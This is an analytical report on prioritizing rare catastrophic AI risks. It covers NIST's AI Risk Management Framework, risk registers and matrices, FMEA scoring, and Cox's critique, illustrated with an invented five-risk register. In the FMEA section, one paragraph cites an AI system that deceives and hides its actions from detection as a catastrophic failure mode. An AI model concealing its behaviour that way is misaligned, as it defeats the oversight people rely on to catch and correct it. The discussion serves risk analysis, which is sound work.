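# Prioritizing low-probability catastrophic AI risks with likelihood-impact methods

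## Likelihood, impact and what the NIST AI framework asks for

Risk prioritization is the part of risk management where an organization decides which risks to deal with first. For each risk, the organization usually estimates how likely a harmful event is over a stated period and how much harm it would do. It then combines the two estimates into a priority and addresses the risks in that order. Companies and public agencies used this method long before they had AI systems, and much of the guidance on AI risk has adopted it.

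Likelihood-impact methods are poorly suited to catastrophic AI risks, such as a model helping someone cause mass death. There is no record of such events from which to estimate a frequency, and the harm would be far beyond the top of any scale designed for business losses.

### Risk, registers and the need to rank

In *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet as well as to the organization using the framework, so its risk estimate should include the deaths of people outside the organization.

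The word "composite" doesn't specify how to combine likelihood and impact. The most familiar method is to multiply the probability of an event by the loss it would cause, which gives the expected loss. Suppose a company faces a 1-in-10 chance this year of a $10 million fine, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected losses are $1 million and $10 million, so the disaster ranks higher even though it is much less likely. When NIST asked the public for ideas in 2021, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, suggested including this formula in the framework, with a specified time period, but NIST left it out. His aim was to keep organizations from looking only at the most likely scenarios.

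Organizations usually keep their estimates in a risk register, a list of identified risks with their ratings and their treatment (whatever the organization does about them, including nothing). An invented register for a company that sells access to a general-purpose model might begin like this:

| Risk | Likelihood over one year | Impact | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives customers wrong billing information | Almost certain | Refunds, complaints | Monthly tests |
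| Model reveals personal data from its training set | About 1 in 10 | Thousands of people exposed, fines | Output filter |
| Model helps someone build a weapon of mass killing | Unknown, "very low" | Mass death | Undecided |

An organization has to rank these entries because it funds the work on all of them from one budget. NIST argues for ranking because no organization can prevent every failure, and one that tries will waste scarce resources and make triage harder.

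Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft of October 22, 2026, explains how technical departments can feed their registers into one risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST says in the bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), that the purpose is to put technical risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can divide money among risks of different types. Those terms suit billing errors and data leaks. The weapon would hurt the company's finances and reputation too, but that is a very small part of the harm.

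### The framework and its passages on ranking

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF on January 26, 2023, as a 2020 law required. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and meant for organizations of any size in any sector. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Map establishes what the system is for and what could go wrong, Measure analyzes and tracks the risks, and Manage assigns resources to them. Each function breaks down into numbered outcomes, which NIST does not intend as a checklist or necessarily as a sequence. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome.

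The ranking starts with Map 5.1, which asks the organization to identify and document the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, beneficial or harmful. NIST says to base these estimates on the system's expected use, the results of past uses of comparable systems, published incident reports, the views of outsiders, "or other data". This is enough evidence for billing errors. For the weapon, past uses and incident reports provide almost no evidence, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the "other data". NIST does not explain what that data might be or how to turn it into a probability.

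Under Measure 1.1, organizations start by measuring "the most significant AI risks" and document those that they will not or cannot measure. This is slightly circular, since they need some idea of a risk's size before they have measured it. For risks that current techniques assess poorly, or for which no metrics exist yet, Measure 3.2 only requires organizations to "consider" ways of tracking them. NIST also warns in the framing chapter that an inability to measure a risk does not make it either high or low. That is correct and a useful warning against complacency, but a ranking needs a place for every entry and NIST supplies no default. One company can mark the weapon "unknown" and send it to the board while another marks it "very low" and files it at the bottom, and both can claim to follow Measure 3.2.

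Manage 1.2 is the prioritization step, in which organizations are to order the treatment of documented risks "based on impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2022) quotes four criteria from the earlier draft of March 2022: impact, likelihood, the resources required to address a risk, and the methods available to address it. It recommends a fifth, "optionality", meaning how far a person can choose not to be subject to an AI system's effects, but NIST did not add it.

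Between that draft and version 1.0, "resources required" became "available resources", which changed the criterion from what a treatment needs to what the organization has. Under either wording, a catastrophic risk with no proven treatment can drop in priority simply because there is nothing obvious to spend money on. That may be a defensible way to allocate next month's engineering time, but it is a poor reason to worry less about the risk.

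NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page for this function, replaces the framework's "and" with "or", so the same outcome reads "impact, likelihood, or available resources or methods". Under the framework's wording, an organization has to weigh all of these, but under the Playbook's it could rank by impact alone, which puts the weapon first, or by likelihood alone, which puts the weapon last. NIST gives no reason for the difference, which may well be a slip. The framework is voluntary, so the difference is unlikely to lead to a court case, but a reader who works from the Playbook has a noticeably looser instruction than one who works from the framework.

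None of these passages contains a formula, a rating scale or a risk matrix, the grid of likelihood against impact that many organizations use. NIST does suggest that systems may deserve higher initial priority if they affect people directly or indirectly, or were trained on sensitive personal data, and lower priority if they interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data. This suits catastrophic risks poorly, because some of them would come from software acting on other software, though NIST immediately adds that such systems can have safety or social consequences downstream. The Playbook also recommends, under Manage 1.3, giving priority to risks that involve physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance or harm to individuals, groups or society, which probably covers every entry in the register above.

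### Back to the organization's own tolerance

Risk tolerance has to fill the remaining gap. NIST defines it as an organization's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives, and states that the framework "does not prescribe" it. Organizations should follow any tolerance set by laws or sector rules. If there is none, they should define a reasonable one and document it under Map 1.5.

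The Playbook's suggested actions for Manage 1.2 all depend on the organization's risk tolerance. It suggests that organizations assign resources relative to their established tolerance, document how they arrived at that tolerance and at their resource decisions, and regularly review and recalibrate the tolerance. Its guidance on how to prioritize therefore relies on a judgment that organizations are expected to have already made.

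For ordinary risks, NIST has good reason to let each organization set its own tolerance. A music recommender and a system that reads X-rays should not share a tolerance, and an agency writing voluntary guidance for every sector can hardly set a single one for all of them. This reasoning is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because most of the people who would bear them are outside the organization that decides how much risk to accept, and a company can be quite willing to accept a small chance of a disaster that falls mainly on others.

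NIST has acknowledged part of the problem. It concedes in the framing chapter that such a framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in settings where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. In the roadmap accompanying version 1.0, NIST lists guidance on developing "reasonable risk tolerances" among its top priorities for further work.

### "Catastrophic risks are present"

In the framing chapter of its AI framework, NIST writes that when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can sufficiently manage the risks. NIST gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

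Likelihood hardly matters for harm that is imminent or already occurring, because such harm is certain or close to it. A catastrophic risk that is "present" is different, because NIST's definition of risk includes probability and the sentence gives none. The surrounding text also doesn't define "catastrophic".

Read literally, the rule stops a project if there is any chance of catastrophe above zero. The company would have to shut down its model before it ever ranked the weapon entry, and few highly capable general-purpose models would pass. Read loosely, the rule treats a catastrophic risk as present only once its level is unacceptable. The decision then depends on the organization's tolerance again, so a company that finds a 1 in 100,000 chance acceptable carries on, and the rule adds nothing to Manage 1.2.

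The two instructions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different decisions. NIST provides for an initial go/no-go decision once an organization has finished mapping, and Manage 1.1 has the organization determine whether development or deployment should proceed. The organization would then use Manage 1.2 to prioritize treatment of the remaining risks. On this reading, it would consider a catastrophic risk when deciding whether to proceed, and would not have to weigh it against billing errors when allocating money. This seems the most sensible reading, but NIST does not spell it out, and the organization would still need a criterion for when a risk is serious enough to stop.

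UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) quoted the sentence as it stood in the Second Draft (August 2022) and urged NIST to keep it. In that version, the halt applied to systems presenting "the highest risk" and was to last until the risks "can be sufficiently mitigated". Version 1.0 replaced "highest" with "unacceptable" and "mitigated" with "managed". The change to "unacceptable" makes sense, because some risk is always the highest, even when all the risks are minor, whereas an unacceptable risk exceeds a threshold. The change to "managed" loosens the sentence, because mitigating a risk means reducing it, while the responses that NIST lists under Manage 1.3 include accepting it. The new wording does not rule out a company resuming work on a catastrophic system once it has formally accepted the danger, although that would be a strained reading.

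The Berkeley researchers also argued that NIST had precedent for naming catastrophes, since the impact scale in SP 800-30, one of its older security guides, includes "catastrophic adverse effect." That precedent does not settle where the threshold for a catastrophe should be. As Schuett and Anderljung quote the guide, its description of a "severe or catastrophic" effect covers both loss of life and major financial loss to an organization, so it could apply to one company's losses as well as to thousands of deaths.

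### What survived of the 2021 concept paper

NIST had once been more explicit about rare disasters. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (December 13, 2021) gave "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" effects as an example of what makes AI risk hard to manage. For catastrophic risks to society, it proposed considering the need to ensure that increasingly powerful AI systems are aligned, meaning that they do what people intend. It also proposed an emphasis on managing the *aggregate* risk from low-probability, high-consequence effects.

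The word "aggregate" matters a good deal for a risk register. Suppose a company lists 50 independent routes to disaster, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year. Someone rating them one at a time would call each of them unlikely and might treat none. But the chance that at least one happens within the year is about 4.9%, or roughly 1 in 20. Comparing only single entries misses this combined risk, and the ratings also depend on how finely the list is divided.

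NIST dropped the passage from the Initial Draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (March 2022). Schuett and Anderljung said the draft's most important omission was its lack of any discussion of catastrophic risks to society, and they asked NIST to restore the original wording. Researchers at UC Berkeley noted the same gap when they commented on the draft.

NIST did not restore them in version 1.0. The executive summary notes only that AI risks can be high or low in probability and in impact, systemic or localized, and long-term or short-term. This list keeps nearly all the old terms but pairs each with its opposite, and the framework draws no conclusion from it. Neither the framing chapter nor the Core tells organizations to add up their rare, severe risks or to ensure the alignment of advanced systems. The idea of aggregate risk survives only partly, in Manage 1.4, where organizations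 document the residual risk to buyers and end users, defined as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". That sum leaves out risks to the general public and has no role in setting priorities.

Version 1.0 improved on the concept paper in some respects. The concept paper had organizations prioritize risks by "measured severity", which would have left no obvious place for a risk that nobody can measure. Version 1.0 dropped that phrase, made likelihood an explicit criterion, and added the sentence about ceasing development.

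### Where the revision stands

NIST is revising the framework. The notices on its websites are undated, but the notice of revision was still up in August 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the new version by early December. The most recent dated item on the main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, is from April 7, 2026, and concerns a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A profile adapts the framework to one kind of system or use.

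President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST has accordingly renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still called the framework the "AI Risk Management Framework" when it was last modified on September 30.

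The White House gave the only public instruction about content in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these subjects appears in Map 5.1, Measure 3.2, Manage 1.2 or the sentence on catastrophic risks, so the instruction does not by itself require NIST to change them. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework. For now, organizations have version 1.0, which the Berkeley researchers also worked from when they wrote profiles that single out catastrophic risks.

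## Building a risk matrix and placing a rare catastrophe on it

The AI RMF lets organizations choose how to combine likelihood and impact, and many use a risk matrix. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to show to a board, but it tends to rank rare catastrophes near the bottom.

### The procedure

The organization first divides likelihood and impact into a few categories each, usually four or five. People who know the system then rate each risk on both scales. A table or formula combines the two ratings into a priority, which the organization uses to sort its risk register.

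The limits of the categories matter more than they seem to, but Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, a critique from the US Naval Postgraduate School, complains that there is no guidance on where to set them. Sometimes the experts who rate the risks set the limits, and sometimes an analyst or company policy does. Wall also cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero. An expert who rates by feel may therefore see little difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000.

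Raters also need a rule for harms that an attacker could cause in several ways. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), which rates attacks on a healthcare system built on a large language model, uses only the likelihood of the most plausible route. This works if one route is much more likely than the others, but it leaves out the combined risk from many unlikely routes, a concern NIST raised in its 2021 concept paper.

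Wall finds that organizations most often calculate a risk score by multiplying the likelihood and impact ratings. He also reproduces a US Army matrix with likelihood rated from 1 to 5 and impact from 1 to 4. The scores in its cells are weighted sums, 0.4 times the likelihood rating plus 0.6 times the impact rating, although Wall describes them as a weighted product. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, just above the 2.6 for a negligible event that is almost certain. Multiplying the same ratings gives 4 for the catastrophe and 5 for the negligible event, so the negligible event ranks higher.

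Some organizations also drop risks below a cutoff. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Its worked example, an AI research assistant, has a relevance threshold of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If a risk must reach both thresholds, a catastrophe rated below 4 for likelihood is dropped, even if its impact is rated 5.

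### NIST's scales for information security

NIST does have a risk matrix, but it is in an information security guide and not in the AI framework. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (September 2012), also called SP 800-30, offers five-level scales that organizations can adapt. These are its levels for accidents and for impact, with the values on its 0-to-10 scale:

| Level | Value | Likelihood of an accident | Impact |
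|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | More than 100 times a year | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 8 | 10 to 100 times a year | A severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss or loss of life |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 to 10 times a year | A serious effect, such as significant financial loss |
| Low | 2 | Less than once a year but more than once in 10 years | A limited effect |
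| Very low | 0 | Less than once in 10 years | A negligible effect |

The frequencies suit disk errors and power cuts. Everything rarer than once in 10 years is in the bottom category, so an accident expected every 11 years gets the same likelihood rating as one expected every 10,000. The top impact level also has no upper limit.

NIST combines the two levels in Table I-2, shown here with the least likely events first and two identical rows merged:

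| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | **Low** |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| High or very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |

A very unlikely event with very high impact is therefore a "low" risk, the same level as an almost certain event with limited effects. NIST describes a low risk as one that "could be expected to have a limited adverse effect". That description fits a mass-casualty attack only if the harm is averaged over time, including all the years without an attack, and nobody has calculated such an average.

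The likelihood in Table I-2 combines two ratings. The organization rates how likely an accident is to occur, or how likely someone is to attempt an attack, and then how likely the event is to do harm. It looks up the overall likelihood in another table. If an attempt is highly unlikely but would be somewhat likely to do harm, NIST rates the overall likelihood "low" instead of "very low", which raises a very-high-impact risk from "low" to "moderate". This is odd, since multiplying one probability by another can't increase it, but it happens to give some rare catastrophes a higher rating. If the attempt is highly unlikely and also unlikely to do harm, the overall likelihood is "very low" and the risk stays "low".

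NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining the numerical values. Multiplying an accident's frequency value by its impact value would give a score of zero to every accident rarer than once in 10 years, regardless of how many people it killed.

### An AI example with percentages

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, describes a matrix that rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a 5 means a chance above 90%. A severity of 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and a 5 is a fatality or more than $10 million in financial damage. The organization multiplies the two ratings and prioritizes the risks with the highest scores.

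The catalogue's short illustration gives no limits for levels 2 to 4 and no time period for the percentages. A 1% chance per year is a much larger risk than a 1% chance per century, so a company would have to add the period before using the scale. The middle levels are easy enough to fill in. The top of the severity scale is harder to fix, because a single death already gets the maximum rating, so a million deaths can't be rated any higher.

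### The risk priority number

Engineers often add a third rating, for how hard a failure is to detect. They use it in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways that each part of a system or process can fail. The US military introduced the method in the 1940s, according to *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022). The analyst rates each failure from 1 to 10 on all three scales and multiplies the ratings to get the risk priority number:

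Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A higher score on the detection scale means that a failure is harder to detect. Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that a 10 means the failure is impossible to detect in advance. The team then works on the failure with the largest risk priority number.

Detection matters for AI because some feared failures involve a system that hides what it is doing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses such a system to illustrate a close relative of FMEA that ranks failures by "criticality". It rates the severity of deception as catastrophic, its occurrence as low but not zero and the chance of detection as extremely low. It concludes that the resulting "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment. The investment may well be justified, but ordinary multiplication doesn't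 produce an extreme score. Ratings of 10 for severity, 10 for difficulty of detection and 2 for occurrence give a risk priority number of 200 out of a possible 1,000, while a middling failure rated 6 on every scale gets 216. Without the detection rating, the deceptive system would fall further behind, with 20 out of 100 against 36.

Category limits vary between industries. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) has an occurrence scale whose lowest category is below 0.01% and whose highest is above 5%. This distinguishes rare failures much more finely than a scale whose bottom category ends at 1%. But these are failure rates in a clinical process, so an AI company can't simply reuse them as yearly probabilities of disaster.

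The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a similar three-part score for its AI products. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, each worth up to 4 points, for a maximum of 64. Severity covers how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, but not how many people are harmed. A hazard with very low probability gets 1 point for likelihood, so it can't score above 16 even if it is permanent, instantaneous and as hard to detect as the scale allows. A high-probability hazard with middling ratings for everything else also scores 16. Besides using this score, NVIDIA puts frontier models in the highest of its five risk categories at the design stage, where an independent committee has to approve a detailed assessment.

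### Five invented risks

The following register is invented, including all its probabilities and losses. It belongs to a company that sells a general-purpose model. The company uses the outer limits from Gipiškis and colleagues, applies them to one year and fills in the middle:

| Rating | Likelihood over one year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 10% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
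| 3 | 10 to 50% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 50 to 90% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Over 90% | Over $10 million |

For each of its five risks, the company has a yearly probability and an estimate of the loss to everyone affected. It multiplies the likelihood and impact ratings to get the score. The last column shows the yearly probability multiplied by the estimated loss.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Likelihood rating | Impact rating | Score | Expected loss per year |
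|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Wrong customer advice | 0.95 | $200,000 | 5 | 3 | 15 | $190,000 |
| R2: Leak of personal data | 0.2 | $5 million | 3 | 4 | 12 | $1 million |
| R3: Discriminatory hiring output | 0.3 | $3 million | 3 | 4 | 12 | $900,000 |
| R4: Help with an attack on infrastructure | 0.005 | $2 billion | 1 | 5 | 5 | $10 million |
| R5: Help with a mass-casualty biological attack | 0.0005 | $500 billion | 1 | 5 | 5 | $250 million |

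The scores make wrong customer advice the company's first priority and put the biological attack last, tied with the attack on infrastructure. But the biological attack has the largest expected loss, about 1,300 times that of the wrong advice. Of the ten possible pairs among the five risks, the scores tie two and put the other eight in the wrong order by expected loss.

Other ways of combining the ratings don't help. If the company treats its five ratings as NIST's five levels and uses Table I-2, R1, R2 and R3 are moderate risks, while R4 and R5 are low. The Army's weighted sum gives R1 through R5 scores of 3.8, 3.6, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.4, which is the same order.

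### Why the largest expected loss shares last place

Nobody made a mistake in rating R5. Its probability is below 1% and its loss is above $10 million, so it belongs in the cell with likelihood 1 and impact 5. The trouble is how much else could belong there. The category limits determine the smallest and largest expected loss that each cell can hold:

| Cell | Risks in it | Smallest expected loss | Largest expected loss |
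|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 5, impact 3 | R1 | $90,000 | $1 million |
| Likelihood 3, impact 4 | R2, R3 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Likelihood 1, impact 5 | R4, R5 | Almost zero | No limit |

R1's cell is fairly informative because any risk in it has an expected loss between $90,000 and $1 million a year. The cell for R2 and R3 covers a wider range but still has lower and upper limits. The cell for R4 and R5 has no limits on expected loss, because the lowest likelihood category has no lower limit and the highest impact category has no upper limit. For example, a 1-in-a-billion chance of losing $11 million also belongs in that cell, although its expected loss is about one cent.

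A score of 5 is reasonable for a risk near the inner corner of that cell, where a 1% chance of losing $10 million gives an expected loss of $100,000. That is less than the expected loss of any of the five risks in the register, so such a risk should rank last. Whoever set the limits may well have had such risks in mind. But R4 and R5 also score 5, and their expected losses are much larger. R4 has half the corner's probability and 200 times its loss, so its expected loss is 100 times larger. R5 has one-twentieth of the corner's probability and 50,000 times its loss, so its expected loss is 2,500 times larger.

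In this register, the missing ceiling is the main problem. The missing floor overstates very remote risks, since their rating can't go below 1 however improbable they are. But it also prevents the company from distinguishing them from risks such as R5, which makes it easier to dismiss the whole category as negligible.

Multiplication then makes the scores look more precise than they are. The wrong advice is 1,900 times as likely as the biological attack, but its likelihood rating is only 5 times as high. The attack would do 2.5 million times as much damage, but its impact rating is only about 1.7 times as high. Both scales give similar ratings to very different quantities, a problem called range compression. The problem is far worse on the impact scale, so the score favors the likely risk. A near-certain loss of $9,000 would also score 5, the same as the biological attack.

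When several risks have similar scores, NIST recommends asking about their immediate and future impact, the expected harm from a single occurrence and whether one event would set off others. These questions would separate R5 from R4, because the biological attack would plainly do more harm. But they apply only among risks with similar scores, so both would still rank below the hiring output.

A higher probability would not raise R5's ranking much either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if no one adds further AI safeguards. Spread evenly, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, or 40 times R5's probability, although the experts were judging the risk from AI in general rather than from one company's model. If the company used 2% for R5, the likelihood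 rating would rise to 2 and the score to 10, still below R1, R2 and R3. R5, the biological attack, would need a yearly probability above 10% to match the score for wrong customer advice, and above 50% to exceed it.

### What the dollar values assume about deaths

Most of the harm in R5 is death, so its $500 billion figure depends on the dollar value the company assigns to each life. Gipiškis and colleagues put one fatality in the same category as a loss of more than $10 million. $10 million is therefore a convenient value to use, though sharing a category doesn't make the two equal. If the company counts each death at $10 million and ignores all other damage, R5 represents 50,000 deaths. With an annual probability of 0.0005, that is an average of 25 deaths a year. If the attack would kill a million people instead, the same $500 billion would come to only $500,000 per death.

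The figure is also based on the assumptions that losses add up, so that 50,000 deaths in one attack are as bad as 50,000 deaths in separate accidents, and that money can measure deaths, refunds and lost job opportunities on one scale. It counts harm to strangers in full, whereas a company that recorded only its own losses would enter a much smaller number, because it could go bankrupt long before paying $500 billion.

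People can reasonably object to any of these assumptions, but R5's place in the expected-loss ranking doesn't depend on the exact price of a life. If the attack kills 50,000 people and R4's $2 billion is all damaged equipment and lost business, R5 has the largest expected loss as long as the company values each life at more than $400,000. R5's impact rating is even less sensitive to the price, because any value above $200 per life puts the loss over $10 million, which is rated 5.

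## Errors that risk matrices produce, and how far they can be repaired

The invented register ranked its two largest risks last even though every rating was correct. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different size (range compression) and can rate the smaller of two risks above the larger one (rank reversal). A company can remove some of these errors by redesigning its matrix, but others remain in any method that sorts risks into a few categories.

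### Cox's three conditions

Most matrices have red cells for the highest priority, green for the lowest and yellow for those in between. Cox, a risk analyst, asked which colorings agree, at least roughly, with the size of the risks. He measured likelihood and impact on scales from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get the size of a risk. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains his argument, which rests on three conditions: weak consistency, betweenness and consistent coloring.

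Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. This is a modest demand, since it places no limits on yellow, but it means that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers 0.4 to 0.6 on both scales, and the red cell beside it covers the same likelihoods but impacts of 0.6 to 0.8. If size is likelihood times impact, a green risk with 0.59 for both has a size of about 0.35, while a red risk with a likelihood of 0.41 and an impact of 0.61 has a size of only about 0.25. A line joining risks of equal size slopes downward across the matrix, because a risk with more impact needs less likelihood to stay the same size. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so these lines cross them, and risks of the same size can fall on both sides of an edge.

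Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row, where likelihood is lowest, if the bottom left corner is green. Every cell in that row contains risks whose likelihood, and therefore size, is close to zero. In a 5×5 matrix, for example, a risk with an impact of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.01 has a size of 0.009, which is smaller than the 0.0225 of a risk in the green corner with 0.15 for both. The same reasoning rules out red cells in the left column, where impact is lowest.

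Betweenness means that a small increase in likelihood and impact should not take a risk straight from green to red. Any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of another color, a condition that no 2×2 matrix can satisfy.

Consistent coloring is based on the idea that risks of equal size should have the same color. No grid can achieve that, so Cox requires it only for the extreme colors, red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image. A cell is yellow if it lies between red and green cells or if its risks overlap with those in both.

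Together, the conditions force every cell in the bottom row and the left column to be green, and they keep red out of the next row and column. Eight to Late omits the full proof but gives its main steps. No bottom-row cell can be red, and the lines of equal risk that pass through the green corner also pass through the rest of the row. Consistent coloring and betweenness then rule out yellow as well. A red cell in the second row would share an edge with the green row below it, which weak consistency forbids. With three colors, a 4×4 matrix can only look like this:

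| Likelihood | Impact 0 to 0.25 | Impact 0.25 to 0.5 | Impact 0.5 to 0.75 | Impact 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 0.25 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Every risk with a likelihood below 0.25 is green, including a 24% chance of the worst outcome on the scale. This rating agrees with the arithmetic, since that risk has a size of 0.24 and the smallest red risk has a size of 0.25.

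Even this matrix can't reliably rank most pairs of risks. Its colors guarantee the right order only when one risk is red and the other is green. If hazards are spread evenly over the matrix, about 22% of random pairs meet that condition, compared with about 12% in the 3×3 version. The colors can't rank two risks that share a color, and a yellow risk may be smaller than a green one or larger than a red one. Cox writes that typical matrices let users correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of random pairs, and gives less than 10% as an example.

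### An impact scale with no upper limit

Cox's theorem seems to imply that rare catastrophes belong in green cells, but only on the assumption that there is a worst possible impact. The invented company's matrix doesn't meet that assumption, because its top impact category starts at $10 million and has no upper limit.

Under weak consistency, the cell that holds the attack on infrastructure (R4) and the biological attack (R5), with likelihood 1 and impact 5, must be yellow. It contains risks larger than some of those in any red cell, so it can't be green, and risks smaller than some of those in any green cell, so it can't be red. A company that cited Cox to justify coloring it green would be misapplying the theorem.

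In the US Army matrix that Wall reproduces, a catastrophe that almost never happens is yellow. This violates Cox's theorem, but yellow is the right color on a scale with no upper limit. The color doesn't help the Army much, because here it means only that the risk could be almost any size.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's harshest finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless" for risks whose likelihood falls as their impact rises, because a random ranking would do better. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates his example. The matrix has two levels on each scale. Risks that are high on both scales are rated high, those that are low on both are rated low, and the rest are rated medium. The likelihood of each risk is a constant minus its impact.

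If the constant is 0.75 and both scales divide at 0.5, four of the possible risks are:

| Impact | Likelihood | Matrix rating | Impact × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every medium risk on this line is at most 0.125, and every low risk is at least 0.125. Using the matrix to rank a medium risk against a low one would therefore always give the wrong order, while tossing a coin would give the right order half the time.

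In this example, the matrix rates the rare, severe risk in the last row too high, because its impact of 0.70 is not large enough to make up for its likelihood of 0.05. The example therefore does not show that matrices neglect catastrophes. In the company's register, losses range from $200,000 to $500 billion, which more than makes up for the difference in likelihood, so the matrix rates the rare, severe risk too low.

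Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells another of Cox's cases in which the frequent risk is ranked too low. One site leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under an old US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, and the larger spill would get the higher priority, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

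Likelihood and impact are often negatively correlated in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management has made hazards with serious consequences rarer. The way companies write risk registers probably adds to the effect, because a product likely to cause mass death would not reach the market and nobody bothers to record a harm that is both rare and trivial. The remaining entries are mostly frequent minor harms and rare disasters.

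Vatanpour and colleagues also tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, mostly using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. The matrix still correctly ranked the medium infections above the low ones, but it compressed the risks, with some in the low category 1,000 times as large as others. To find a reversal, the researchers had to generate four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated the real TT virus low, with an estimated risk of 10.

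They conclude that the problem is real but was limited in this case. That conclusion is fair, but their matrix was better than most. Each of its categories covered a factor of 10, and its frequency scale went down to about one in a million.

### Rankings that depend on conventions

Some matrix rankings change even when the risks stay the same. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the oil industry journal JPT, summarizes a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They searched a database of petroleum papers for risk matrices and found 527 papers. They dropped 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended matrices and demonstrated one, and removed repeated examples, which left 30.

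In 25 of the 30 papers, a higher rating meant a more likely or more serious event. In the other five, a *lower* rating did. This sounds like a harmless matter of taste, but it changes the ranking when a company multiplies the ratings. If 1 is the worst rating instead of 5, the smallest product comes first, and the order of the invented register changes:

| Risk | Ascending product | Rank | Descending product | Rank |
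|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Wrong customer advice | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 |
| R2: Leak of personal data | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 |
| R3: Discriminatory hiring output | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 |
| R4: Help with an attack on infrastructure | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 |
| R5: Help with a biological attack | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 |

The two attacks move from last place to second, which is an improvement, but only because of the direction of the numbering.

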